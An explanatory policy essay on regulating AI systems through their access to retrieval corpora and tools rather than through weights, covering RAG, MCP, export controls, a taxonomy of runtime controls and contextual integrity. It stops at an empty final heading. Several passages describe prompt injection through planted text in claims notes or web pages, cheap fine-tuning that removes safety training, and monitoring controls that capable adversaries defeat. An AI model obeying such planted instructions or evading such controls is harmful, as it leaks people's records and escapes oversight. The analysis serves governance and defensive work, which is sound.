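# Regulating AI systems through the data and tools they can reach instead of through model weights

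## What a rule on access would regulate

A deployed AI system combines a trained model with document collections it can search and outside programs it can operate. The model is a file of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the output becomes useful, and anyone who holds the file can copy it. The organisation that runs the system (the deployer) adds the collections and programs. Lawmakers can attach legal duties to either part. A weight-level rule governs training, holding, releasing or exporting a model. An access rule governs which collections, search indexes or tools a deployed system may query, and on whose behalf. Whether access rules are easier to enforce than weight-level rules depends largely on how a system looks things up.

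### One question through a deployed system

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) follows a single request through an insurer's assistant. An officer asks whether a household policy covers water damage from a burst water heater and what the status of claim 4471 is. The model's weights probably contain neither answer, because the policy wording may have changed since training ended and the insurer had no reason to publish its claims notes. So the assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). While answering, it searches a collection called the retrieval corpus for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input.

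Software prepares the documents before anyone asks a question. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance from Germany's data protection authorities, describes the usual design. The software cuts the documents into short passages, or chunks. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages close in meaning receive vectors close to each other. A vector database stores the vectors together with the chunks. How the documents are cut matters because chunks of fixed length can separate a clause from the exception that qualifies it.

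When the officer asks a question, the same embedding model converts it into a vector too. The retriever, which is the search component, returns the chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's vector. The system adds these chunks to the question, and the language model generates its answer from this extended prompt.

Distance measures only how similar two texts are in subject. A note on a different customer's burst geyser may be closer to the question than the policy's exclusion clause, and as Darapaneni and colleagues point out, the vector store has no information about what the officer may see unless the deployer supplies it. Filters that enforce these permissions are an addition to the design. The vectors need protection too. The book cites 2023 work by Morris and others that turned vectors back into most of the original text, so a rule that covered the documents but not the index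 would leave a second copy unprotected.

Two other features of the process matter for regulation. First, the model receives the deployer's instructions, the officer's question and the retrieved chunks as one undifferentiated sequence, so it can treat a sentence planted in a claims note as an instruction. Second, the text may remain after the exchange in the conversation history, in a cache that serves the next officer with a similar question, and in logs that may be used in later training.

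### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge fetched on request

Apart from that last possibility, the training corpus and the retrieval corpus are used separately. Developers use the training corpus to set the weights, and the model then runs without it. A deployed system searches the retrieval corpus for every question. The Datenschutzkonferenz points out that a deployer can correct, delete or disclose a database entry with ordinary tools, because the system builds the extended prompt anew each time and the model stays unchanged. It regards the same operations as largely unsolved for information that a model has learned. It also notes that a deployer can open parts of the database to some departments and close them to others, but cannot control which users may draw on which facts in the weights.

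This gives an access rule something definite to regulate, but the rule would not control every fact the system can use. In the ideal version of RAG, the corpus supplies all the facts and the model supplies only the language. The German authorities acknowledge that current systems do not always work this way. Models can add facts from training without being asked, and some tend to repeat those facts even when the retrieved text contradicts them. Researchers have also extracted memorised training text from GPT-2 and a deployed version of ChatGPT. Based on this evidence, Darapaneni and colleagues call a model a container of data as well as a function. Blocking access to a corpus prevents the system from retrieving a fact there, but the model may still supply the fact if it is also stored in the weights.

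### Tool calls

The status of claim 4471, by contrast, probably sits in a database that changes daily, so the model would naturally get it through a tool, which is an outside function it can call. Tools can search the web, query a database, send an email or make a payment. The model produces a short structured message with the tool's name and arguments, and ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input. A system that does this over several steps to complete a task is an agent.

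Most of the discussion of tools below assumes the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard by which AI applications find and call tools. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification distinguishes hosts, clients and servers. A host is the application that the user works with. It creates clients, each of which keeps a connection to exactly one server. Servers offer tools to call, resources to read and prompts to reuse. A server may be a program on the user's machine or a remote service that another company runs. The host is responsible for the security boundaries between servers, so an assistant can be connected to a claims database and an email service without connecting the two to each other.

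The Model Context Protocol version of 28 July 2026 removed sessions, the first major change listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Under the preceding version, a client opened a session with a remote server, and every later request had to carry the session's identifier. In an example that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project published with the release candidate, a search for "otters" becomes a single self-contained request. One header gives the operation, a tool call, and another gives the tool's name, "search". Software between the client and the server can therefore sort or limit calls without reading the message body, and the server must reject a request if its headers and body do not match. The project also standardized the names of the identifiers used to trace a call in logs from the host through the server to whatever the server calls next.

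The project said it made the change so that routing would take less processing and servers could scale on common web infrastructure. The change would also be useful to a regulator, because a tool gateway (software between a model and its tools that checks each call against a policy) can now find the tool's name in a fixed place. But the name alone is enough only for the broadest decisions. To decide whether a particular officer may see claim 4471, the gateway has to read the call's arguments and know something about the officer. MCP is also a convention among developers, so a deployer can connect a tool directly to an application instead.

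### Three things a law can address

A legislator worried about the insurer's assistant could intervene at three points. A law on weights would govern who may train the underlying model, publish it or send it abroad. A law on access would govern whether the assistant may search claims notes, which notes it may search, and for which officers. A law on use would govern what the insurer does with the answer. In the example, the officer reads the reply and writes "not covered" on the file, so generated text becomes a record on which a claim depends. A law on use might require a person to check the policy wording before the officer records the decision.

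The same weights can serve an insurer, a hospital and a fraudster, so regulators writing a rule on weights have to consider every later use. A rule on access concerns one deployment and can be as specific as the records involved. A rule on use can be more specific still, but it takes effect after the system has retrieved the information and somebody has seen it.

Access and use are easy to distinguish when a tool only reads data, but much harder when it acts. If an assistant can call a function that updates a claim, sends a letter or triggers a payment, the call is already the use. Darapaneni and colleagues observe that the difference between an assistant that answers and one that can take such actions "is not in the model". It lies in the permissions, which are often left over from a prototype whose builders granted them broadly for convenience. For tools that act, a rule on what the assistant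 can reach is the last point at which a law can intervene before the consequence.

### Rules on weights and where they stand

The best-known weight-level rules count the arithmetic operations used to train a model instead of inspecting its weights, on the theory that more computation produces a more capable and therefore more dangerous model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the existing thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and places additional obligations on it, if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total. This presumption is in force. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report on models above 10^26 operations. Neither rule imposes any duty concerning what happens when the model runs.

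That omission leaves developers room to avoid the threshold. Ansari cites four ways from Pistillo and Villalobos to build a highly capable model below a training threshold: fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of other models, expand an existing model, or use more computation when answering. The fourth needs no additional training. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take 10^24, a tenth of the European threshold, in a model that samples many answers or reasons at length.

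The United States also tried to control the weights themselves. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models to any destination. The Bureau reasoned that a model's design is often public or open to reverse engineering while its weights are costly to reproduce, and that every copy held abroad adds to the risk of theft or diversion. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, in *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), the control covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It applied only to closed-weight models, whose developers do not release the weights, and exempted open-weight models, which anyone may download and run.

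Exporters were to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. The text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect, although its obligations no longer had any practical effect. It also found that the announcement was itself a rule that the Department had to submit to Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the original rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in effect since 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster confirms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the export classification for model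 weights no longer exists.

The control was in the regulations for about 22 months, but no exporter ever had to comply with it. This does not prove that exports of weights can't be policed, because nobody tried to police them. A future attempt may also face a constitutional objection. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether weights count as speech and argues that any licensing regime for them should include free-speech protections either way.

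American export law already treats handing over a thing differently from letting someone use it. The law firm Wiley explains the history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). For years the Bureau of Industry and Security held that a company hosting software on an American server exported nothing when foreigners used it remotely, provided they could not download it. From 2009 it took a similar view of rented computing power. The November 2026 rule narrows that position by requiring a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The rule concerns a customer's access to machines rather than an AI system's access to data and tools, and the licence still applies to the chips. But it shows a regulator moving toward control of the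 service when controlling the object alone left a gap.

### What makes a rule enforceable

How easy a rule is to enforce depends on whether an authority can identify the party that owed the duty and detect a breach, whether anyone can undo the breach afterwards, and how hard the rule is to evade.

The responsible party is easiest to identify when few parties could have acted, and only a handful of companies can train a frontier model. Once a model is deployed, responsibility is spread among more parties. Ansari distinguishes the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it, the user who queries it, and anyone who later fine-tunes it or builds software around it. These are often different people, and the insurer's case would add the operator of each outside tool server. An access rule has to specify which of them is responsible for a forbidden query.

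A model's use of data and tools can be easier for a regulator to observe than its training or the copying of its weights. Copying weights leaves the original file unchanged, and a regulator relies heavily on the developer's account of how much computation a training run used. A database query or tool call can leave a log entry with the time, the user and the name of the tool, but this helps only if the deployer keeps a log and the regulator is allowed to read it.

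Access and weights differ most in how easily they can be withdrawn. If a deployer deletes a document or withdraws a credential, the next query that needs it will fail. Published weights cannot be recalled, and after release the provider's usage policy is, in the words of Darapaneni and colleagues, "a document, not a control". But withdrawing access does not retrieve what the system has already shown to an officer, stored in a cache or sent in an email.

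How hard a rule on access is to evade depends on who is trying to evade it. Ansari rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems while they run and finds that fifteen already rest on technology in commercial use. That finding applies when the deployer cooperates and the user has low or moderate skill. None of the twenty is adequate against a capable state that operates the system itself. Individuals also face different obstacles. A clerk who wants a neighbour's claim file would have to defeat the insurer's controls, which may be hard, while someone who already has a copy of the file and runs an open-weight model at home has no gateway to get past.

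## Policy arguments for and against moving the rule from weights to access

The case for access rules rests on four premises:

1. Nobody can recall released weights, whereas access to a corpus or tool is a continuing relation that somebody can cut off.
2. Much of a deployed system's capability comes from the tools and supporting software that a deployer adds to the model.
3. Whether a system does harm depends largely on context, and the organisation that runs it knows the context better than the developer who trained the model.
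4. Corpora and tools have operators whom an authority can find.

If all four conditions hold, duties attached to access should be easier to enforce than those attached to weights. Each condition holds for only some systems.

### What an authority can take back

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) explains why regulators can't control model weights once they are released. Copies cross borders, so no single jurisdiction is likely to contain them. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed versions on home computers, without the monitoring that a cloud service allows. Safeguards trained into the weights are also easy to remove. Gomes cites 2024 work by Qi and others, who undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. Their method worked on an open-weight model and on a closed one, which they modified through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

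Controls outside the model hold up better when the weights are retrained. Ansari points out that a policy check or an isolated environment for tools can survive retraining, unless the person who retrains the weights also controls the surrounding software.

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for legislators from the Institute for Law & AI, compare cloud computing to banking. A cloud provider can cut off a customer at once, much as a bank can freeze an account, while an export restriction on chips takes time to have an effect. The comparison also fits a database that deployers can only query, but not one they can download. Curl and Rozenshtein contrast computing power with data, which people can easily copy and share. Once a deployer has downloaded a whole register, taking it back is as hard as taking back a downloaded model. A developer that keeps its weights private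 and sells use of its model over the internet can also suspend a customer at any time.

The irreversibility argument therefore supports access rules only where the operator of the corpus or tool keeps the data and answers requests one at a time, rather than handing over files.

### Where capability and harm arise

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, observe that the most powerful systems now combine several models with other software, and that their risks come partly from the combination. In one example, a developer has a capable agent without knowledge of non-public data on biological threats, and a much weaker model with some. Connecting the two could create serious risks that neither poses alone. A rule on what the agent may query could catch these risks, which a threshold applied to each model separately could miss.

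Other capabilities need no outside connection. A model such as OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, can produce a better answer by computing for longer, and a tool gateway would register nothing unusual. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect some of the most worrying properties, such as a tendency to deceive, to arise during training, when a model's users can do little to detect them. An access rule could limit what a deceptive model reaches but would not reveal the deception.

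The need for context is a stronger argument for regulating access. Curl and Rozenshtein think very few harms are recognisable without context, and give child sexual abuse material as one exception. A detailed answer about virology may help a vaccine programme or a weapons programme, depending on who asked and why. Their rule of thumb is that the earlier in the supply chain a rule applies, the blunter it is. A restriction on chips, for example, constrains medical research as much as weapons research.

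A deployer can often tell who made a request, so access rules can be more precise, but someone has to monitor particular uses. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that this monitoring may be impractical at scale and may fall to organisations without the resources or incentive to do it well. Ansari adds that monitoring individual queries is more like surveilling communications than like financial reporting, and that it is unsettled how much of it privacy law permits.

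A gateway also has less context than the argument requires. It can verify that an officer at the insurer handles water-damage claims, but not whether the officer is opening claim 4471 to work on it or because the claimant lives next door.

### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply

An insurer's claims database has an obvious operator, but the open web, which a search tool reaches, has millions. This makes it hard to define who counts as a supplier. Curl and Rozenshtein describe the problem for training data, and it also applies to retrieval. A narrow definition would miss companies that scrape websites, while a broad one would burden Wikipedia and individual bloggers. Suppliers can also move abroad. In the United States they may have a constitutional defence, because the Supreme Court held in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* that creating and disseminating information is speech.

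Even where every party is easy to find, the law has to choose which of them to hold liable. Curl and Rozenshtein start from a principle of tort law that puts liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party who can prevent a harm most cheaply and effectively. They test it on a system that gives plausible but false medical advice. Reasonable people will disagree about who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, the platform that spread the advice could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it.

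They still draw some presumptions from the principle. Developers and deployers are usually best placed to prevent unpredictable failures such as invented facts. The user is presumed responsible for deliberate misuse. Platforms should be responsible for what they can see, such as a suspicious pattern of purchases, but not for harms they could prevent only with information they lack.

The insurer knows which officer may read which file and can build those permissions into its search software, while the model's developer does not know them. The principle therefore favours an access rule that makes the insurer responsible when an officer sees the wrong claim. The principle is harder to apply if a sentence planted in a claims note makes the assistant email the file to a stranger. The insurer could have withheld the email tool, but the developer could have made the model harder to fool for all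 its customers at once. If the law regulated only access, the developer would have no legal reason to do so.

Curl and Rozenshtein point out that enforcement also needs an agency with the authority, expertise and budget to act. They stress that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, which is an argument for logging queries and tool calls. Rules on deployers have an advantage here because agencies for medicine, road safety, employment and securities already supervise many deployers. But these agencies' rules can overlap, so a health chatbot that also answers insurance questions may fall under two conflicting sets of obligations.

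### Which controls exist today

In a taxonomy published in September 2026, Ansari tries to establish which controls a regulator could demand now. Ansari chose 20 mechanisms from 27 candidates. Six monitor the system, seven verify that the monitoring is truthful, and seven enforce limits. Each mechanism needed an academic source and evidence from vendors' documentation, and had to work differently from the rest. Ansari searched the May 2026 documentation for Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Vertex AI by keyword and did not read it in full.

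Ansari grades the fifteen mechanisms whose technology is already in commercial use as "currently deployable". Of the other five, Ansari rates two as achievable within two or three years, two as still needing research, and one as speculative. The top grade does not mean that the technology would pass an audit or withstand an attack.

Ansari also rated how well each mechanism resists attack. He crossed three levels of capability with four roles (developer, deployer, user and modifier) and judged each mechanism against the twelve resulting adversaries. Four of the twenty mechanisms concern data or tools. The table shows the number of adversaries in each category for these four and, for comparison, for output filtering.

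| Mechanism | What it does | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing of tool calls | Lets the provider confirm that nobody has altered a call | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Retrieval logging | Records which documents the system retrieved and cited | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Action permissions | Checks each action against a written policy | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Tool authorisation and sandboxing | Runs tools in an isolated environment | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
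| Output filtering | Blocks or alters forbidden output | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Of the twenty mechanisms, thirteen are adequate against a user of low capability, six against one of medium capability and three against one of high capability. Against a highly capable state deployer, three remain partly effective and the other seventeen are inadequate, mostly because such a state runs the model on its own machines, outside the platforms that provide the meters and filters the mechanisms need. Tool-call signing remains partly effective because the state would have to compromise the provider's signing keys to get around it.

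Retrieval logging is the weakest of the four controls, although an access rule for corpora would depend on it most. All four vendors offer it, but none makes the logs tamper-evident, and the model generates the citations. A dishonest deployer could therefore alter the record a regulator relies on.

Ansari also examined who could use each mechanism and found that none of the four is a primary lever for a national regulator acting directly. Action permissions and sandboxing are primary levers only for cloud platforms and marketplaces, which operate the environment agents run in. A legislator who accepts this assessment would write access rules for those platforms as well as for individual deployers.

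To check the reliability of these ratings, a second rater, an engineer not previously involved in the work, independently graded the readiness of seven mechanisms chosen at random. The two raters agreed on five (71 percent) and differed by one grade on the other two. Given how often each rater used each grade, they would have agreed on about 39 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible, which here is (0.71 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39), or about 0.53. Ansari's headline figure of 0.74 comes from a version of kappa, chosen in advance, that penalises small disagreements only lightly. With only seven items, changing a single grade would move that figure by about 0.13.

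The sample included only one of the four mechanisms for data and tools, the signing of tool calls, and the raters disagreed on it and one other mechanism. The engineer graded it near-term because no complete chain of signed calls and reasoning is in wide use. Nobody re-rated the judgments about adversaries, so they remain one expert's reasoned opinion. The taxonomy is good evidence that vendors sell the components of an access rule, which anyone can check in the vendors' documentation. It does not measure how often deployers switch on those components or how often the components fail.

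### Anyone with the weights can build the rest

The most serious objection to access rules is that a person with an open-weight model needs nobody's permission to use it. They can index their own documents, connect their own tools and run everything at home. Ansari accepts that account checks, licences and signed tool calls become ineffective when the platform is the deployer's own laptop.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, give a reason to expect such systems to improve relative to the best. They compare leading developers with someone who has a fixed training budget of $1,000. Their starting point is a published scaling law under which a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls with training computation C:

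L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Each year, cheaper hardware multiplies the effective computation a dollar buys by 1.4, and better algorithms multiply it by 2.8, so a small fixed budget buys about 3.9 times as much. The leaders also increase their spending 3.57-fold a year, so their effective computation grows about 14-fold. But both losses fall toward the same floor of 1.7, so the gap between them first widens and then closes. With these values, the gap peaks a little over three years after $1,000 was enough to train a leading model. Under an older scaling law, it peaks after about ten years.

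People who only run models catch up faster, because the size of model they can run on a fixed budget grows about ninefold a year, according to the estimate that Gundlach and colleagues adopt. Prices and test scores for commercial models fit that part of the prediction. The evidence on training is inconclusive, and by one rough measure the gap was constant or growing. Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether their result holds for models trained on model-generated data or by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that nearly every frontier company has adopted this kind of reinforcement learning since o1. The forecast of convergence is therefore uncertain, but the objection does not depend on it, because an open-weight model only has to be good enough for the task.

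Access rules can still protect guarded records and services from users of open-weight models. Weights do not contain today's claims file or the password to a payment account, so a user has to get those from the organisation that holds them, which checks credentials the same way whatever model the user runs. Access rules can do little about harm that needs only public information, data that has already leaked and ordinary software. For that danger, they are a poor substitute for rules on the models themselves or on the chips that run them. Gomes and Ansari both turn to such rules.

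Gomes also warns that restricting people's access to open-weight models, without offering a supervised alternative, may push them toward channels that are harder to monitor. Gomes cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 percent said their organisation suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey does not show that the bans caused this use, but it suggests that a ban alone will not stop it. Restricting what an approved assistant may read could also push people toward such tools, since an officer whose assistant refuses to open a file might paste it into a public chatbot instead.

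### Regulating a few companies instead

Only five to ten American companies build frontier models, but almost any business may deploy one, so Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that rules on use can burden far more people than rules on developers. Their main example is HB 1709, a Texas bill under active consideration until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and larger corporate users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to services or opportunities, such as insurance or a job. The bill counted even minor steps toward a decision as decisions. On their reading, an employer that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the ad.

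Ball and Ramakrishnan do not favour rules triggered by a model's properties either. They would regulate the company, for example any that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A spending threshold would need revising less often than a threshold for training computation. The company's duties could also cover dangers not tied to a particular model, such as the theft of a secret algorithm or sabotage by an employee.

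An access rule can avoid the worst of HB 1709's breadth by naming particular databases or kinds of tool and placing the first duty on their operators. An employer drafting a job advertisement would then have no duties under the rule. The rule would reduce the burden less for widely used tools such as email, because every deployer would still have to set permissions and keep records.

Company-based regulation also leaves a gap that access rules could fill. An insurer that buys its model from another company would fall far below a billion-dollar threshold for research spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan confine their proposal to frontier risks and do not present it as the only form of AI regulation. A legislator could require the developer to guard its algorithms and also require the insurer to guard its claims notes, since the two duties address different failures.

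### Who gains from control over access

Rules that let operators shut out AI systems may also help them shut out competitors. In *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, Boulos (2025) complains that Amazon blocks ChatGPT and other AI tools, and that Salesforce, which owns Slack, changed its terms to stop companies such as the AI search company Glean from using Slack data. Amazon has also sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent. Boulos wants people to have a legal right to use any software they choose to access their own data and the services they depend on. He is head of policy at Imbue, which builds tools for AI agents and would benefit from such a right. His examples show that platforms refuse access, but they don't show how much users lose as a result.

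The right that Boulos proposes is also an access rule, but it requires operators to admit AI systems instead of forbidding them to do so. The two kinds of rule can conflict. If a law makes a platform liable for whatever an outside agent does with its data, the platform has a defensible reason to refuse every agent except its own. A legislator could reduce that risk by having a public authority set the security conditions and requiring operators to admit any agent that meets them. Platforms could then no longer choose which competitors to admit, but the authority would have to test agents, which a simple prohibition would not require.

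### Regulating outputs instead

In *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI*, a 2026 report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Daniel Castro recommends that governments regulate harmful outputs and leave training data largely alone. He argues that rules on training inputs are difficult to enforce, partly because removing what a model has learned remains a research problem. If a system reveals protected personal data, he recommends that the authorities treat it like any other unauthorised disclosure.

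That argument largely reverses for a retrieval corpus, because an operator can delete a document from it. An output rule also has to recognise sensitive information after the system has processed it, whereas a permission check can keep the file out of the model's input. Output rules and access controls are compatible. Experiments on deletion show that a model may retain some of the information an operator has removed, and an output rule could catch it.

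The choice between regulating weights and regulating access matters more for agents, which can act with a user's credentials. The ITIF report describes data that are "private-but-available", such as a person's email, which the public cannot read but that person's assistant can. Hidden instructions in a web page or message may trick the assistant into misusing those credentials. Castro nevertheless recommends only voluntary transparency norms for agents, so that people know when they are dealing with a machine. Under such a norm, the recipient of a payment would learn that software had sent it, but there would be no added check that the account holder had authorised it. A permission on the payment tool could require that check before any money moved.

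## Contextual integrity as a theory of which access is appropriate

Whoever writes an access rule needs a standard for deciding which requests are legitimate. Before the insurer's gateway can check a request, somebody must decide which officers should see which claims, and on what conditions. Many privacy scholars in law and computer science take this standard from contextual integrity, a theory developed by Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech.

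Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, set out to explain what is wrong with public surveillance. Older theories struggled to do this because people who walk past a camera or fill a shopping trolley are not hiding anything. She built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of "spheres of justice" and argued that each social context has its own norms about information. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, explains that her article distinguished two kinds of norms. Norms of appropriateness govern what people may reveal in a context, so a patient tells a doctor about an illness but not about a salary. Norms of distribution govern where the information may go next. Nissenbaum (2010), in her later book *Privacy in Context*, wrote that people care most that information flows appropriately, and denied that privacy is a right to control information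 or to keep others from it.

### The five parameters of a flow

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes every flow of personal information by five parameters:

- the data subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the information type, such as a diagnosis or a school grade
- the transmission principle, which is the condition on which the information passes, such as consent, confidentiality, a legal requirement or a judge's warrant

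The theory describes people by their roles. It matters that a recipient is a doctor, because doctors have particular training and duties. Nissenbaum also insists on specifying all five parameters. She argues that a description missing one of them is ambiguous and that different people will fill the gap differently. Two large survey experiments she ran with Kirsten Martin supported this view.

The list helps identify a change that other accounts miss. A street camera removes a transmission principle, reciprocity, because people can see which passers-by are looking at them but not who is watching the footage. This is true even if the camera records only what any passer-by could see, as its defenders may say.

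### How to judge a new practice

A flow that departs from an established norm is treated as a violation at first, but it may turn out to be justified. Nissenbaum presumes that the established norm is right, because it probably reflects a compromise that people with different interests have already reached. She then compares the old practice with the new one by asking first who gains and who loses, then how the change affects ethical and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and finally whether it serves the purposes of the context.

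Her approach differs from ordinary weighing of interests because it considers the purposes of the context. Patients who fear that their records will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and other people's. That is a reason for confidentiality even if employers would gain more from the records than patients would lose. The same reasoning supports reporting an infectious disease to public health officials whether or not the patient agrees.

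Suppose a hospital replaces its record search with an AI assistant that an outside company hosts. The patients, the doctors and the type of information stay the same, but the company is a new recipient. The hospital would have to show that the assistant improves treatment, and that patients will not become less candid once they know who handles their records.

### Norms as conditions on messages

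In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), including Nissenbaum, translated part of the theory into logic so that software could check it. In their model, agents acting in roles send each other messages about people, and a trace is the history of these messages. A norm is a condition that a trace either meets or breaks. Barth and colleagues showed that such norms can express the requirements of privacy legislation. In *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, Datta, Blocki and colleagues describe how later work extended the approach to the whole of two American privacy laws, the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act on financial information.

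The formal version separates positive norms from negative ones. A positive norm permits a message if some condition holds. HIPAA, for instance, lets a hospital disclose health information for treatment. A negative norm permits a message only if a condition holds, as when HIPAA requires the patient's authorisation for psychotherapy notes, with a few exceptions such as use in treatment by the therapist who wrote them. A message complies if it satisfies at least one positive norm P and every applicable negative norm N:

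(P1 or P2 or … or Pn) and (N1 and N2 and … and Nm)

A message therefore fails if no positive norm supports it. Nissenbaum's own wording is more lenient, since she also accepts flows that violate no norm.

Each norm is a formula in its turn. Datta and colleagues give a simplified hospital policy, which in lighter notation reads:

if send(a, b, m, t) and health(m, q), then [doctor(b, q, t) and purpose(m, treatment)] or [consent(q, a, b, s) for some time s earlier than t]

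In words, if a sends b a message m at time t, and m contains health information about q, then either b is q's doctor at that time and the purpose is treatment, or q has already consented to the transmission.

### Why a list of readers is not enough

A conventional access list records who may read which file, so it covers the recipient b and the message m in the formula above but omits most of the rest. Barth and colleagues draw the same contrast with role-based access control, which attaches permissions to job titles. The norms in their framework also depend on whom the information is about, how it travels, and what people did before or must do afterwards.

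A duty to act afterwards is particularly hard to express in a list. Under HIPAA, a hospital may enter an unconscious patient in its directory without offering a chance to object, but must offer one once that becomes practicable. Nobody can verify at the time of disclosure that the hospital will do so. Barth and colleagues therefore distinguish an action that meets every present requirement from one after which the whole policy can still be satisfied.

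Other conditions depend on what somebody thinks or intends. HIPAA allows a hospital to alert the police to a patient's death if it suspects a crime, and it allows disclosures whose purpose is treatment. Datta and colleagues leave purposes and beliefs for a human expert to decide. Their software gives each element of a policy one of three values (true, false or unknown), checks whatever it can against the logs, and returns a shorter policy of only the unknown parts. An auditor can run it again when more information arrives. A hospital could also run it before an action to list the conditions that somebody still has to check.

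Datta and colleagues conclude that access control cannot enforce such policies without audits. These audits need tamper-evident logs, which the vendors in Ansari's survey do not offer for retrieval.

Nissenbaum allows a simpler system when the setting fixes some of the parameters. Her examples include access control inside a hospital, where the recipients are staff, the subjects are patients, and the types of information are few. But connecting the system to web search and email removes the justification for simplifying, because the information can then reach anyone.

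### A hospital assistant with four connections

Imagine a hospital assistant that can search patient records, search an index of medical literature held on the hospital's own servers, search the web, and send email. Three norms apply, each in the order sender, recipient, subject, information type, transmission principle:

- **Treatment:** (hospital, clinician treating the patient, patient, medical record, for the patient's treatment)
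- **Therapy notes:** (hospital, anyone except the therapist who wrote them, patient, psychotherapy notes, only with the patient's authorisation)
- **Disease reporting:** (hospital, public health authority, patient, diagnosis of a notifiable disease, as the law requires)

The norms on treatment and disease reporting are positive, and the norm on therapy notes is negative. The hospital also runs a corpus filter, which checks the user's role, the patients in that user's care and the label on each document before any text reaches the model. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter of this kind that never reads the request, so the way a request is phrased cannot widen access.

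| Request | Verdict | What the verdict turns on | Can the corpus filter decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physiotherapist asks for the therapy notes of a patient she is treating, who has not authorised it | Refuse | Document label and missing authorisation | Yes |
| A doctor opens the chart of a patient she is treating because he has applied to rent her flat | Refuse | Purpose | No |
| A doctor asks for research on a patient's rare disease, and the assistant puts his age, village and diagnosis into a web search | Refuse the web search | Later recipient (the search company) | No |
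| A doctor asks the assistant to email a patient's tuberculosis result to the health authority | Allow | Later recipient (the authority) | No |

The physiotherapist's request satisfies the treatment norm because the notes are part of the record, but it fails the norm on therapy notes. The filter can detect this if the hospital labels the notes correctly and keeps a register of authorisations.

The doctor with the flat gives the filter the same role, patient and file as a doctor preparing for an appointment. Software like that of Datta and colleagues would return one unresolved condition, that the purpose is treatment. The hospital could make her type in a reason, but she could lie. An auditor might later notice that she opened the file on a day when she had no appointment with the patient and wrote no note, but that evidence about her purpose did not exist when she requested access.

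When the doctor asks the assistant to search for research, she may read the patient's chart and the assistant may read it on her behalf. The violation occurs when the assistant puts the patient's details in a web search query. The same query would reach no outsider if the assistant sent it to the hospital's own literature index. A tool gateway could block the web search, but it would have to detect that an age, a village and a rare diagnosis can identify the patient without his name.

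The email is easier to check, because a gateway can compare its address with a list of public health authorities. The corpus filter cannot control where the doctor sends the result. If she addressed the email to the patient's employer instead, the filter would make the same decision, because the doctor may read the result in either case. Thornton and colleagues accept this limit and claim only to govern which documents their filter delivers.

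Purpose is hard to represent in the theory as well as in the software. It is not one of the five parameters, so the treatment norm has to express it as a transmission principle. Anupam Datta, who worked on the formal version, urged Nissenbaum to add use as a sixth parameter. By 2019 she was increasingly persuaded, partly because a company barred from receiving certain data can buy the company that holds them. The GDPR already makes purpose limitation a separate duty.

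### Disputed norms and missing ones

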